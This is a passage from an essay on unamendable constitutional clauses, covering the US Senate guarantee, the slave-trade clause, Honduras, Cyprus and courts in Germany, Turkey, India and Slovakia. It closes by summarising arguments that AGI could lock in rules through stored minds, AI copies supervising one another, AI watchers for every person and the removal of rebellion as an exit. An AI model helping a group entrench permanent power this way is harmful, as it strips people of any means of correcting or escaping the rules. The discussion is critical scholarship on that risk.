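Whether the reversed votes were harmful depends partly on one's politics, but people who make an allotment of power permanent cannot know which side it will eventually favour. The Republican Party did not exist in 1787, and its advantage came from where Americans later settled and how they came to vote.

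In *Dead Hand Constitutionalism*, Andrew Friedman calls the clause relatively uncontroversial and says it has caused virtually no strife. That could mean Americans accept it or see no point in fighting it. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan of New York, one of the larger states, predicted in 1995 that the country would have to address the question sometime in the next century.

### Whether the small states needed the guarantee

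Defenders of equal votes argue that the small states would not have joined the union without them. The deadlock in the convention is good evidence of this, but weaker evidence that the votes had to be permanent. The small states had already accepted the compromise when Sherman proposed making it permanent, and they stayed after his proposal failed. Delaware and New Jersey later ratified the Constitution unanimously, so they might have accepted less, though the other delegates could not have known that.

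The argument also fits the later states poorly. Wyoming joined in 1890 and had no foreign ally to turn to, yet it received the same guarantee as Delaware without having to bargain for it.

The guarantee of equal Senate votes may add little in practice, since any amendment already needs the approval of 38 states. The thirteen smallest states, which have less than 5 per cent of the population, could block a change to the Senate even without it. Most of the effects that researchers have measured therefore come from equal votes themselves rather than from the guarantee. It would matter more if some small states came to support a change while others still opposed it.

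### The guarantee that expired in 1808

The temporary protection for the slave trade was also in Article V. The *Records of the Federal Convention* show that on 10 September 1787 John Rutledge of South Carolina said he could never let states that were "not interested in that property and prejudiced against it" change the articles on slavery. The delegates added the temporary ban on amendments to satisfy him. Until 1808, Congress could not prohibit the import of slaves, and no amendment could give it that power.

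An earlier draft would have let Congress act in 1800. When the convention extended the period, Madison objected that twenty years would "produce all the mischief that can be apprehended" (quoted in the National Park Service's *August 25, 1787*). Others expected slavery to disappear anyway. According to Cabot's *Why may not our country be enriched by that lucrative traffic?*, Oliver Ellsworth of Connecticut predicted that in time it would "not be a speck in our Country".

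The delay helped bring South Carolina and Georgia into a union that could later ban the trade. Madison, in *Federalist, no. 42*, wished Congress could have banned it at once, but thought it "a great point gained in favor of humanity" that the trade might end after twenty years. If the two states had stayed out of the union, they could have imported people for as long as they liked. But George Mason of Virginia, in a speech reprinted in the University of Chicago Press' *Article 1, Section 9, Clause 1*, called the trade "diabolical in itself" and said that, much as he valued union, he would not admit the southern states on these terms.

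Yearly estimates in Statista's *Estimated annual number of slaves who embarked on ships in Africa* add up to about 88,000 people landed directly from Africa between 1788 and 1807. Historians' totals for the slightly longer period from 1783 vary widely. Cabot cites one of 92,000 and a later one of 170,000. All these figures exclude people who died during the crossing and children later born into slavery.

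The clause was not responsible for every arrival. States could ban the slave trade themselves, and by 1798 all of them had. But South Carolina reopened its ports to the trade at the end of 1803, and ships brought about 67,000 enslaved people there over the next four years. Under the clause, Congress could not stop the ships. It could have imposed a tax of ten dollars a person, but every proposal to do so failed.

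Those 67,000 people are probably the best rough measure of the harm the guarantee did, though Congress might not have acted promptly even if it had been free to. The deadline may also have made the last years worse, because traders knew that the legal trade could soon end. Nearly 33,000 people arrived in Charleston in the final year, though growing demand from cotton planters and from newly acquired Louisiana also contributed.

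The expiry date made the guarantee much easier to end. President Jefferson signed a ban in March 1807, ten months before it could take effect. An ordinary law was enough because the clause had only suspended Congress's existing power over foreign trade.

An expiry date on the guarantee of equal Senate votes would have achieved far less. After the guarantee expired, the Constitution would still have given each state the same number of votes, and changing that would still have required the approval of three-quarters of the states. An expiry date is most useful when the people a rule restrains can act without the consent of those it protects.

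In 1861 Congress proposed the Corwin Amendment, which would have permanently forbidden the federal government to abolish slavery in the states, but the Civil War began before enough states ratified it. Friedman cites it as an example of a moral judgement that no generation should be able to impose on later ones.

### The Honduran ban on re-election

Honduras's 1982 constitution limited presidents to a single four-year term. Article 374 prohibited amendments to that limit and to Article 374 itself, which ruled out the two-step method that Portugal's parliament used. Under Article 239, an official who tried to change the rule would lose office immediately and be barred from public office for ten years.

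Hondurans had reasons to distrust presidents who wanted to stay in office. Tiburcio Carías won a four-year term in 1932 and remained in power until 1949, with the help of a new constitution. Military governments ruled for most of the 1960s and 1970s. After 1982 the limit seemed to work, and six elected presidents left office on schedule.

The seventh, Manuel Zelaya, wanted to ask voters in June 2009 whether the general election that November should include a referendum on calling an assembly to write a new constitution. The courts ruled the vote illegal. Zelaya renamed it an opinion poll and went ahead, and the Supreme Court issued a warrant for his arrest. On 28 June soldiers took him from his home and flew him to Costa Rica. Congress replaced him with its own president, Roberto Micheletti, a member of Zelaya's party. The Organization of American States suspended Honduras for almost two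 years.

Friedman concludes that even an eternity clause that seems harmless can cause tremendous upheaval. The clause probably contributed to the upheaval in this case. Because nobody could lawfully amend the term limit, anyone who wanted to relax it had to argue for a new constitution, which threatened far more people than changing one article would have. Presidents of Brazil, Argentina and Colombia had avoided this problem by having their term limits amended. The penalty for proposing a change also let Zelaya's opponents argue that he had forfeited the presidency through the poll itself.

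However, Zelaya's opponents had other reasons to want him removed. He had joined an alliance led by Venezuela, raised the minimum wage by about 60 per cent, and lost the support of much of his own party. It is also unclear whether he was trying to stay in office. Hondurans would have elected his successor on the same day as the proposed referendum, so a new constitution could at most have helped him return later.

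The term limit did not authorise the way Zelaya was removed, either. The constitution forbade the authorities to expel any Honduran citizen. In 2011 a truth commission concluded that the removal was a coup, although it also criticised Zelaya for defying the courts.

### A different result under the same text

Later events help separate the effects of the clause from those of the political conflict. In December 2012, Congress, then led by Juan Orlando Hernández, dismissed four of the five judges in the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber. Hernández became the country's president in 2014. In April 2015, in a case brought by a former president and legislators from Hernández's party, the chamber ruled that the ban on re-election could not be applied because it conflicted with rights to free expression and political participation.

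Hernández ran again in 2017 and won by less than two percentage points. The count was so irregular that the head of the Organization of American States called for a new election. The UN human rights office reported that security forces killed at least sixteen people in the protests that followed.

The clause's text was the same in 2009 and 2015, but Zelaya had faced a hostile Congress, court and army, whereas Hernández had powerful allies in all three. Hernández's own party had supported Zelaya's removal. The clause therefore seems to have shaped the 2009 crisis more than caused it. It gave one side a legal argument and ruled out a milder route, but it did not stop a president with enough allies.

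The ruling also removed more protection than an ordinary amendment might have. The court set aside the ban and put no limit in its place, whereas legislators able to amend the rule might have replaced one term with two. The court's reasoning looks weaker now, since the Inter-American Court of Human Rights advised in 2021 that there is no human right to unlimited re-election.

### Power-sharing in Cyprus

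The 1960 constitution of Cyprus gave Greek and Turkish Cypriots permanent shares of government power that both could use from the start. Greece, Turkey and Britain had settled the main terms in 1959, after a violent campaign by Greek Cypriots who wanted union with Greece. Many Turkish Cypriots wanted to partition the island. The constitution ruled out both union and partition.

Greek Cypriots made up about 77 per cent of the population and Turkish Cypriots about 18 per cent. The president had to be a Greek Cypriot and the vice-president a Turkish Cypriot, and each could veto decisions on foreign affairs, defence and security. Turkish Cypriots had three of the ten ministries, 30 per cent of the seats in parliament and of civil service posts, and 40 per cent of the army. Tax laws needed a majority among each community's representatives.

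Article 182 made 48 "basic articles" unamendable, including the core of this arrangement. This was meant to reassure former enemies, as with Albert's reconciliatory entrenchment, but by dividing power instead of granting amnesty. Amending any other article required the votes of two-thirds of the representatives from each community.

Deadlock began almost at once. Turkish Cypriot representatives refused to renew tax laws in 1961, partly because the government was slow to fill their share of civil service posts. The vice-president vetoed a plan for mixed army units, so the promised army never formed. The two sides also disagreed about the separate town councils that the constitution required. In April 1963 the constitutional court ruled against measures that each side had taken, and its neutral president, the German lawyer Ernst Forsthoff, resigned soon after.

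On 30 November 1963 President Makarios proposed thirteen changes to the constitution. They would have abolished the vetoes and the separate majorities, united the town councils and courts, and brought the Turkish Cypriots' share of public posts into line with their share of the population. Several affected basic articles. Turkey rejected the proposals, and fighting broke out on 21 December. Hundreds of people died over the following months, and about 25,000 Turkish Cypriots left their homes. Turkish Cypriot ministers and representatives stopped taking part in the government. Greek Cypriots generally say these officials withdrew, while Turkish Cypriots generally say they were forced out.

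By the summer of 1964, both of Cyprus's highest courts had lost their neutral presidents and could not sit. Parliament, now without its Turkish Cypriot members, merged the two courts. The new court upheld the merger in *Attorney-General v. Ibrahim* under the doctrine of necessity. The doctrine allows a government to depart from the constitution if an emergency is unavoidable, no other remedy exists, and the response is proportionate and temporary.

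The departure has lasted more than sixty years. Parliament now has 80 seats, and the 24 reserved for Turkish Cypriots are empty. The Republic has put many of Makarios's thirteen proposals into effect without formally amending the basic articles. Turkey invaded in 1974, after a coup backed by the military government in Greece, and the island is still divided.

### Rigidity or bad faith

Some blame the constitution because its vetoes could stop the government from taxing people or forming an army, and there was no lawful way to revise them. Others argue that it failed because powerful people on both sides did not want it to work.

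A secret document from Makarios's circle, now called the Akritas plan, is good evidence of bad faith. It described how to persuade other countries that the constitution was unworkable, remove its protections, and prepare the way for union with Greece. It also included plans to use force if Turkish Cypriots resisted. Historians disagree about how closely Makarios followed it. Turkish Cypriot leaders had their own plans for a separate administration, and both communities had armed groups.

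The Cypriot constitution worked as written for little more than three years, and the population hardly changed in that time, which also suggests that changing circumstances were not the main problem. The representation was not unusually lopsided either. Turkish Cypriots' share of seats in parliament was about 1.6 times their share of the population, whereas Wyoming's share of seats in the US Senate is more than eleven times its share of the population.

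The ban on amendment may not have mattered much by itself. If the basic articles had followed the same amendment procedure as the rest, Turkish Cypriot representatives could still have blocked all thirteen proposals. The ban did its own harm by also ruling out changes both communities might have accepted. In talks that began in 1968, Turkish Cypriot negotiators were prepared to give up the vice-president's veto and accept a smaller share of posts in return for more local self-government. Makarios would not accept that much self-government, and the talks had produced no settlement by the 1974 coup.

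Bad faith therefore seems to have been the larger cause, but the basic articles made it more dangerous. Each community could paralyse part of the government, and neither could offer the other a lawful change to those articles.

### Why people keep the power a clause gives them

People with a permanent share of power may refuse to give it up even when everyone could gain from a deal. Suppose a proportional Senate would be worth $100 billion to the larger states and cost the 33 smaller ones $60 billion. The larger states could pay the smaller ones $80 billion, and each group would be $20 billion better off. But Article V requires the consent of every state that loses its equal vote, so any one of the 33 could hold out for most of the gain. The smaller states would also have to trust Congress to keep paying after they gave up the votes they could have used to defend the payments.

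This problem can grow without any change to the text. As Congress admitted more states with small populations, more states stood to lose relative power if Senate seats were assigned by population, and the smallest states came to have more to lose.

Unlike a guaranteed seat or veto, a term limit gives nobody a lasting share of power. It benefits voters and future candidates, who may be poorly organised, while the person with the most to gain from escaping it is already president. The main danger is that a president will get around the limit, as Hernández did, whereas the main danger with a guaranteed seat or veto is that nobody will be able to remove it when it becomes harmful.

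Drafters who want to limit a group's guaranteed power therefore need to do so before the group has much more to lose. They could let extra votes shrink automatically as populations diverge, or set an expiry date that takes effect without the group's approval. South Carolina and Georgia, for example, accepted an expiry date for the slave-trade clause in 1787, when it was twenty years away. When Congress debated banning the trade in the winter of 1806–07, representatives from across the South fought the ban, but the Constitution no longer gave them a way to postpone it.

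## Unamendable principles and the courts that interpret them

Unlike guaranteed seats and vetoes, clauses that protect human dignity, democracy or republican government give nobody a share of power to defend, and almost everyone can support them. They are the closest thing in national constitutions to the thin guarantees that some writers want for a post-AGI world. But their wording is so general that how much harm they do in the long run depends heavily on how judges read them.

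### Germany's eternity clause

Article 79(3) of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution of 1949, forbids amendments that affect the division of the country into states, the states' role in federal lawmaking, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20. Article 1 declares human dignity inviolable. Article 20 makes Germany a democratic and social federal state in which all public authority comes from the people. The drafters remembered how the Weimar Republic, Germany's first democracy, had fallen to the Nazis. They left most individual rights off the list, so parliament can amend the articles on free speech or property as long as it respects dignity and the other listed principles.

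The Federal Constitutional Court has decided only a handful of major challenges to amendments under this clause. In 1970 it upheld, by five votes to three, an amendment that let the government intercept people's post and telephone calls, often without telling them, and replaced court review with review by a body that parliament appointed. The majority reasoned that a principle stays intact if an amendment departs from it only in a special situation and for good reasons. The dissenting judges feared that this test would let parliament gradually erode a principle.

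In the 1990s the German constitutional court upheld amendments that restricted asylum and prevented the return of land expropriated under Soviet occupation. In 2004 it upheld an amendment that let the police bug homes, but struck down much of the ordinary law implementing it because that law did too little to protect dignity. *Judicial Review of Constitutional Amendments in Turkey* (Özbudun 2019) reports that the court had never annulled an amendment for breaching the eternity clause.

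The court has also limited the clause's effect on party politics. It banned a neo-Nazi party and the Communist Party in the 1950s, but in 2017 it declined to ban another neo-Nazi party, the NPD, which it thought too weak to achieve its aims. *Eternity Clauses and Electoral Democracy* explains that the judges added that a party does not threaten democracy merely by opposing something in Article 79(3). A monarchy or a centralised state can be democratic, so Germans may campaign for either, even though parliament could not lawfully introduce them by amendment.

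### France and Norway

France's Constitutional Council refuses to review whether amendments comply with the republic clause of 1884, which leaves politicians to enforce it. They failed to do so in 1940. On 10 July, after Germany defeated France, members of both chambers met in Vichy and voted 569 to 80 to let Marshal Philippe Pétain write a new constitution. The next day Pétain made himself head of a new "French State". A court with the power to annul the vote could hardly have saved the republic while German troops occupied much of the country. The 1946 constitution restored the clause and banned amendments during foreign occupation.

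Norway's constitution forbids amendments that contradict its principles or alter its "spirit". A strict court could have used those words to preserve almost anything from 1814, including the ban on Jews entering the country and the Lutheran state religion. But no Norwegian court has ever annulled an amendment, and parliament lifted the ban in 1851, gave women the vote in 1913, and ended Lutheranism's status as the state religion in 2012.

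These clauses have done little harm, for different reasons. The French clause forbids something that hardly anyone wants. Norway's wording is too broad to count as a careful choice of principle, and it has caused few problems because Norwegians read it narrowly. The German principles are well chosen, but politicians have repeatedly wanted amendments that arguably breached them, so avoiding harm there also depends on narrow readings. Those readings weaken the protection, and Germans whose calls the government intercepted after 1970 might reasonably have preferred a stricter court.

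### How the Turkish court extended a narrow clause

Contiades and Fotiadou (2019), in *Constitutional Resilience and Unamendability*, observe that abstract eternity clauses make judges the guardians of what is permanent. Turkey's 1961 constitution, for example, made only the republican form of government unamendable, like the French constitution. In 1970 the Turkish Constitutional Court ruled that this protection covered every characteristic of the republic listed in another article, including democracy, secularism, human rights and the rule of law. Özbudun points out that almost any amendment affects at least one of these.

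In 1971 Turkey's parliament amended the constitution so that the Constitutional Court could review only the procedure by which amendments passed. The court annulled four more amendments between 1975 and 1977 anyway. It reasoned that parliament could not even propose an amendment to a protected principle, so proposing one violated the procedure. The drafters of the 1982 constitution, who worked under military rule, tried again to limit the court, allowing it to check only whether enough members had voted for an amendment and whether parliament had debated it twice. But they also made many more principles unamendable, some of them as vague as "national solidarity".

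In February 2008, 411 of the 550 members of Turkey's parliament voted for two constitutional amendments meant to let women wear headscarves at universities. One guaranteed equality in the use of public services. The other said that nobody could lose the right to higher education unless a law expressly provided for it. The headscarf ban came from two of the Constitutional Court's own rulings, in 1989 and 1991, and not from a law. In June the court annulled both amendments by nine votes to two because it held that they violated secularism.

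The judges argued that secularism is a condition of democracy and guarantees both freedom of religion and equality before the law. They also feared that students who wore headscarves would pressure those who did not. The European Court of Human Rights had taken a similar concern seriously in 2005, when it upheld a Turkish university's ban, but its decision allowed Turkey to have such a ban without requiring Turkey to keep one.

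Özbudun calls the ruling a "usurpation of power" because it went beyond the constitution's list of what the court could review. No other member of the Council of Europe, the continent's main human rights organisation, had such a ban at its universities. Roznai and Yolcu (2012), in *An unconstitutional constitutional amendment*, accept that parliament's power to amend is limited, but argue that the court could review only procedure and that the amendments did not infringe secularism in any case.

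The ban mainly affected women who had to uncover their hair, study abroad or give up a degree. It largely ended in late 2010, when the national higher education authority told universities to stop enforcing it. Neither the clause nor the court's ruling had changed, so the authority had informally relaxed a rule that three-quarters of parliament had been unable to amend.

The court became much more cautious once the governing party, the AKP, gained control of the judiciary. In 2016 it refused to review an amendment that exposed many members of parliament to prosecution. *A View on the Future of Judicial Review of Constitutional Amendments* (Acar, 2019) examines that decision. In 2017 a narrow majority of voters approved amendments that concentrated power in the presidency. Turkey's unamendable clause had kept headscarves out of universities for a time, but it did not prevent either change.

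### India's basic structure doctrine

India's constitution has no unamendable clause, but its Supreme Court created the equivalent in 1973. The head of a Hindu monastery in Kerala had challenged limits on how much land the monastery could own. The court ruled, by seven votes to six, that parliament could amend any provision but could not destroy the constitution's "basic structure". The ruling gave parliament more freedom in one respect, because the court had ruled in 1967 that no amendment could reduce fundamental rights.

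Defenders of the doctrine point to the state of emergency of 1975 to 1977. After a court found Prime Minister Indira Gandhi guilty of electoral malpractice, parliament amended the constitution to bar courts from hearing disputes about her election. The Supreme Court struck that amendment down, though it upheld her election on other grounds. In 1976 parliament declared that its power to amend had no limits and that no court could question an amendment. The Supreme Court struck that down in 1980. Without the doctrine, a temporary majority might have permanently removed judicial review.

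The doctrine did not protect people the government detained during the emergency. In 1976 the same court ruled that they could not ask a judge to decide whether their detention was lawful.

Critics object that judges invented the limit and have never fully listed what it protects. International IDEA's *The constitutional regulation of the power of courts* says that courts make "the ultimate claim of judicial power" when they review amendments without any basis in the constitution's text for doing so. In 2015 the court annulled an amendment, passed almost unanimously, that would have let a commission including the justice minister choose senior judges. The court said this threatened judicial independence. That may be right, but the ruling also preserved the judges' own control over appointments, and parliament could not overrule it by amendment.

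### Slovakia's unwritten core

Garlicki and Roznai's *Introduction* identifies Slovakia's court as the first in Europe to annul an amendment on the basis of an unwritten core, in January 2019. Amending the Slovak constitution takes only 90 of the 150 votes in a single chamber. Parliament had used this procedure in 2014 to require security checks on all judges and judicial candidates. The security authority could gather information from the secret services, and judges who failed could lose their posts.

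Politicians said the security checks on judges would restore trust in the courts. I-CONnect's *Slovak Constitutional Court Strikes Down a Constitutional Amendment* notes that Slovakia's judiciary regularly had the lowest perceived independence in the European Union. But the government could have used the reports from these checks to blackmail judges, and nobody outside the security services could verify them. The Constitutional Court had struck down an ordinary law with similar checks in 2009, and it accused parliament of writing the checks into the constitution to avoid review.

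The judges ruled that the constitution has an implicit core, which includes democracy, the rule of law and judicial independence, and that the court can annul amendments that breach it. They based this power on an article that makes the court the protector of constitutionality, a thin basis because the article does not mention amendments. The judges also suggested that the people could approve a change to the core by referendum, which would have left the final decision to citizens. Verfassungsblog reports that the court later ruled that the core limits referendums too.

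In December 2020 parliament amended the constitution to forbid the court to review amendments (Ľalík 2020, *Slovakia on its way to Illiberal Democracy*). When opposition politicians challenged the ban, the court rejected the case in 2022 because the ban was itself an amendment, which the court could no longer review. It still insisted that the core was unamendable. Slovakia now has permanent principles that its highest court recognises but cannot enforce against an amendment. The 2019 ruling probably did more good than harm, because the security checks were a real danger to judges, but the court's power to review amendments lasted less than two years after it.

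### Whether courts protected democracy or obstructed it

Individual rulings can support almost any view of these clauses, so a larger sample is useful. For *Constitutional Review of Constitutional Amendments*, Hein examined 153 decisions from 1945 to 2016 in which European constitutional and supreme courts ruled on whether amendments were constitutional. Hein assessed whether each court had acted compatibly with democracy and tested possible explanations, such as how politicians appointed the judges and whether the constitution had an entrenchment clause.

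Courts let most amendments stand, but most of their annulments obstructed democratic choices instead of protecting democracy. The main factors behind this pattern were the country's level of democracy, the politicisation of judicial appointments and the fragmentation of the party system. Entrenchment clauses also contributed, because they usually gave people grounds to challenge an amendment and judges the opportunity to review it.

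A companion paper, Hein's *Constitutional Entrenchment Clauses as Measures of Militant Democracy*, covers 114 decisions from the same period. In 28 of them, courts relied on an entrenchment clause to annul an amendment, mostly in Central and Eastern Europe and Turkey after 1990. Only about a third of those rulings helped protect essentials such as democracy or the rule of law. Hein concludes that the clauses are not an effective way for a democracy to defend itself.

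That is a poor record, but counting rulings treats them all as equally important. If nine of the 28 were protective and nineteen obstructive, the average protective ruling had to do more than about twice as much good as the average obstructive one did harm for the clauses to be beneficial overall. Stopping a president from abolishing elections would easily do that much good, but stopping a minor abuse would not. The count also leaves out harmful amendments that politicians never attempted because they expected to lose in court.

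Sorting the rulings also takes judgement. Someone who believes democracy depends on strict secularism would call the headscarf ruling protective. A 2009 Czech case is hard to classify too. After the government lost a vote of confidence, almost every party wanted an early election, and parliament passed a one-off amendment to end its own term. The vote was 172 to 9 in the lower house and 56 to 8 in the upper. One member objected to losing the rest of his term, and the Constitutional Court annulled the amendment because it applied to a single case instead of setting a general rule.

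The court compared the danger to the collapse of the Weimar Republic, a comparison that *Eternity Clauses and Electoral Democracy* reasonably finds exaggerated. The election moved from October 2009 to May 2010, and the delay may have changed who won. But parliament responded by adopting a general procedure for dissolving itself by a three-fifths vote, which was a better rule than another one-off amendment.

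The pattern across countries may also mislead. Garlicki and Roznai report Acar's observation that courts in healthy democracies either refuse to review the substance of amendments or review it without annulling any. Courts are more willing to annul amendments where democracy works badly. This might be because activist courts damage democracy or because bad amendments force courts to act. A troubled political system could also produce both bad amendments and bad judges.

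### Governments that erode democracy

The best reason to keep unamendable clauses is that they might slow down a government that is dismantling democracy by lawful steps, even if they cannot stop it. They may also make the abuse obvious to other countries and give opponents time to organise. EUCANet's *Friends or Foes?*, a summary of a talk Suteu gave in 2020, sets out this argument before criticising it.

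Suteu replies that governments of this kind can use unamendable principles as easily as their opponents can. Hungary is her clearest example. In 2016 the government wanted to resist a European Union plan to share out asylum seekers, and proposed an amendment requiring the state to defend Hungary's constitutional identity. The amendment fell two votes short in parliament. Within weeks, the Constitutional Court, which the governing party had filled with its own appointees, ruled that it could protect that identity against European law anyway. It cited a 2009 ruling in which the German court had drawn a similar limit from Article 79(3). The Hungarian ruling relied on a doctrine meant to protect democracy, and it gave the government much of what parliament had just refused.

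A government can also avoid amendments. Garlicki and Roznai quote the constitutional scholar Gábor Halmai, who argues that unamendable rules would not have saved democracy in Hungary or Poland. Hungary's government adopted a new constitution, while Poland's relied on ordinary laws that a compliant court left in place.

Even judges who are not loyal to a government may do little to check it if they are slow to rule. In 2019 India's parliament passed a law that eased the path to citizenship for migrants from Afghanistan, Bangladesh and Pakistan who belonged to any of six religions, but not for Muslims. Opponents filed more than 140 petitions, many of which relied on secularism, long part of the basic structure. The Supreme Court had still not ruled when the government put the law into effect in 2024.

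Precise wording would help a little, since a captured court could read hostility to migrants into "constitutional identity" much more easily than into a ban on torture. But a captured court can undermine any unamendable clause. According to Pozsár-Szentmiklósy (2025), *Review of Silvia Suteu, Eternity Clauses in Democratic Constitutionalism*, Suteu finds that these clauses are most common, and most necessary, where democracy is fragile. Those are also the places where people can least rely on independent judges to enforce them.

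### Proposals that nobody makes

An unamendable clause might also discourage people from proposing changes at all. If so, a count of rulings would miss some of the harm it does. Turkey's constitution explicitly forbids members of parliament even to propose changing the protected articles.

Israel's constitution consists of separate Basic Laws and has no eternity clause, but barring parties from elections can have a similar effect. In 1965 officials disqualified the Socialist List, a mainly Arab party, because it did not accept Israel's existence as a Jewish state. No statute gave them that power, but the Supreme Court upheld the decision. *Eternity Clauses and Electoral Democracy* describes the concern that, because Israel's parliament also writes its constitutional laws, keeping a party out of parliament keeps its constitutional proposals from reaching a vote.

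This exclusion prevented debate about an issue that deeply divided citizens. Defenders of the exclusion answered that the list shared the aims of a movement the state had already banned as a threat to its existence. The Supreme Court later treated the 1965 decision as an extreme measure, and no party has been excluded on that ground since. But a 1985 law made such disqualifications part of the constitution, so a party may soften its programme to avoid being disqualified.

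Nobody has measured how many proposals unamendable clauses prevent. Researchers would have to find reforms that people wanted but dropped, then show that the clause was the reason rather than a lack of support. Discouraging some proposals, such as abolishing elections, is also a benefit. The people most likely to be harmed are those who want a modest change involving a protected principle, such as a different balance between religion and the state, and cannot tell in advance whether a court would allow it.

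### Clauses that nobody has tested

If nobody has tried to break an unamendable clause, there is no evidence of how well it protects or what harm it does. If no German parliament ever wants to abolish democracy, an effective clause and an ineffective one will have the same record. The wiretapping and asylum cases tested how strictly the judges read Article 79(3), but none involved a government trying to end free elections. France's experience in 1940 is closer to a real test, but it took place during a military defeat and without a court to enforce the clause.

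In Germany, the protection might last roughly six years against a movement that held two-thirds of both chambers of parliament. Such a movement could pass an amendment abolishing free elections, and it could also choose every new constitutional judge, since each chamber elects half of them by a two-thirds vote. A panel of eight judges hears each major case. If the panel splits evenly, it cannot find that the constitution has been breached, so the movement would need to choose only four of the eight. Judges serve twelve-year terms, and if those terms were evenly spaced, four seats would open in about half that time.

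A six-year delay is valuable because Germany would normally hold at least one federal election in that time. The movement might try to shorten the delay by amending the constitution to add more judges. The existing judges would then have to decide whether Article 79(3) forbids that.

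## Whether the record carries over to rules enforced by AI

A German movement that wanted to end free elections could wait for judges to retire and then choose their successors. People have escaped harmful rules in a similar way, by replacing the judges who interpreted them. If AI systems interpreted and enforced a rule, they would never have to retire, so national constitutions might be a poor guide to how much harm the rule would do.

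In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give the most detailed argument that this could happen. They argue that AGI would make it possible to record a complicated goal without losing any detail, and to build institutions that competently pursue it for millions or perhaps trillions of years. They claim only that this is feasible, and say little about how likely it is.

### How an institution could outlast its founders

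A written rule holds little information. Nobody can work out from the Bible what its writers would have thought about a technology they never imagined. With AGI, people could store a mind instead of a text. The mind might be a digital copy of a human brain, or an AI system that had questioned the founders at length about how they would settle difficult cases. When a new dispute arose, the institution could start up the stored mind, explain the facts and ask for a decision.

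Digital storage can also be extremely reliable. Suppose each copy of the data has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, and errors in different copies are independent. With three copies, the chance that most are wrong is about three in a million, and with five it is about one in a hundred million. If the institution kept copies in many places and replaced any it lost, only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could destroy them all.

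Systems that pursue the goal have to keep learning about the world, which might gradually change their values. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the institution often reset most systems to a state it has tested, and have copies that have learned less supervise those that have learned more. For important decisions, the institution could brief several fresh copies of the stored mind in different ways and check whether they agree. If an argument kept changing the systems' values, the institution could keep them from encountering it. At the extreme, it could halt all progress in philosophy and technology so that no new kind of case came up.

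The institution would also have to survive its enemies. One premise of the argument is that it starts with "uncontested military and economic dominance", at least for a time. It could then build loyal AI systems that outnumber people, and assigning one to watch each person would use only a small part of its output. The main enemy that might still be stronger is an alien civilisation.

Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about storage and outside threats solid. They are less certain that people can give AI systems the intended goals, which they acknowledge is an unsolved problem, and keep those goals from drifting. They are especially confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because a society could achieve it by stagnating. But a society that stopped all change would give up every later improvement, so the surest way to make a rule permanent could be one of the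 most harmful.

### Which exits AGI would close

*AGI and Lock-in* lists foreign intervention as one of four reasons why past governments did not last. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after twelve years because Germany lost a war. Foreigners can also unsettle a government by example. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith partly because they could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier. AGI would remove this source of change only if one institution or alliance came to dominate the world.

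Ageing and death also bring change, because successors have different views. Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. Ageing may have less effect on how long rulers stay in power. An analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would hold power for only four more years if nobody aged. AI systems would not age, so this source of change would disappear wherever they made the decisions.

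New technology can also change values, as the printing press did by helping Protestantism spread. Such changes would stop only when people had made all the major inventions, or when one group was so dominant that no invention could help its rivals overtake it. Until then, AGI would probably speed them up. Finnveden and colleagues expect that a single year could bring a great deal of upheaval.

The last source is rebellion. Many governments have fallen because soldiers or officials joined a revolt or refused to stop it. If loyal AI systems did those jobs, a revolt would have to succeed without help from inside the government.

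With these changes, AI enforcement could block each of the ways people have escaped constitutional rules. Replacing a constitution usually requires soldiers and officials to go along with it. Reinterpreting one often requires new judges, as it did when Roosevelt's appointees allowed Congress to restrict child labour. Neglecting a rule requires officials who are willing not to enforce it, like those who stopped enforcing Turkey's headscarf ban.

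Drafters would still decide whether to allow amendment, and an AI system could enforce an amendment procedure as faithfully as a ban on amendment. Finnveden and colleagues think it might be good to have an institution that resists every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as voting or moral reflection, but an unamendable clause would block those too.

### A constitution with its drafters on call

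*Persistent Path-Dependence* (MacAskill, 2025) describes how a dominant power could make a constitution permanent by training an AGI to understand it and giving the AGI the goal of enforcing it. The AGI might run the country itself, or every military and police system might obey the constitution and consult the AGI when the text's meaning was unclear. The government would store copies of the AGI in several places and reload the original from time to time to check that the systems doing the daily work had kept their goals.

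MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means, instead of leaving it to the Supreme Court. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of the essay, adds that the ghosts' views would be "decisive". But Madison and Hamilton disagreed in 1791 about whether the Constitution let Congress create a national bank. Somebody would have to decide in advance which drafters to store and how to settle disputes between them, and those choices would be as permanent as the text.

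A single country could do this within its own borders, and two countries could bind themselves to a treaty if each could verify that the other's military and police systems would obey it. MacAskill also thinks that permanence could build up gradually. A government that is secure for 10 years might use that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. Seven such periods, including the first, would last 1,270 years. If the government had a 90 per cent chance of surviving each period, it would have a 48 per cent chance of lasting that long.

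This matters for thin guarantees because, as MacAskill suggests, the world might start by committing only to some minimal moral norms, and this could lead to much more extensive lock-in. Institutions built to enforce a short list of norms could later enforce a longer one.

In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) doubt that a dominant institution would arise in this way. No institution in history has met the definition, and they see no obvious reason why the many groups in a democracy would agree to create one. Contracts, elections and laws already let people make commitments of different strengths and lengths. History is limited evidence, since nobody has had AGI, and Finnveden and colleagues point out that a world government has not been technologically feasible for long. Dominance also matters less over shorter periods, since a clause could be inescapable in one country for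 several generations even if foreign powers eventually overthrew its government.

### What old rules would have cost with no exit

The rules in the table come from earlier sections. Most of them bound people for a few decades at most.

| Rule | Years before people escaped it | What ended or weakened it |
|---|---|---|
| Basic articles in Cyprus | 4 | Doctrine of necessity |
| Collective ownership in Portugal | 13 | Amendment |
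| US protection for the slave trade | 19 | Expiry date |
| Ban on re-election in Honduras | 33 | Reinterpretation |
| Ban on Jews entering Norway | 37 | Amendment |
| Annuity frozen at $4 in Canada | 149 | Court ruling and settlements |
| Equal votes in the US Senate | 237 so far | Nothing yet |

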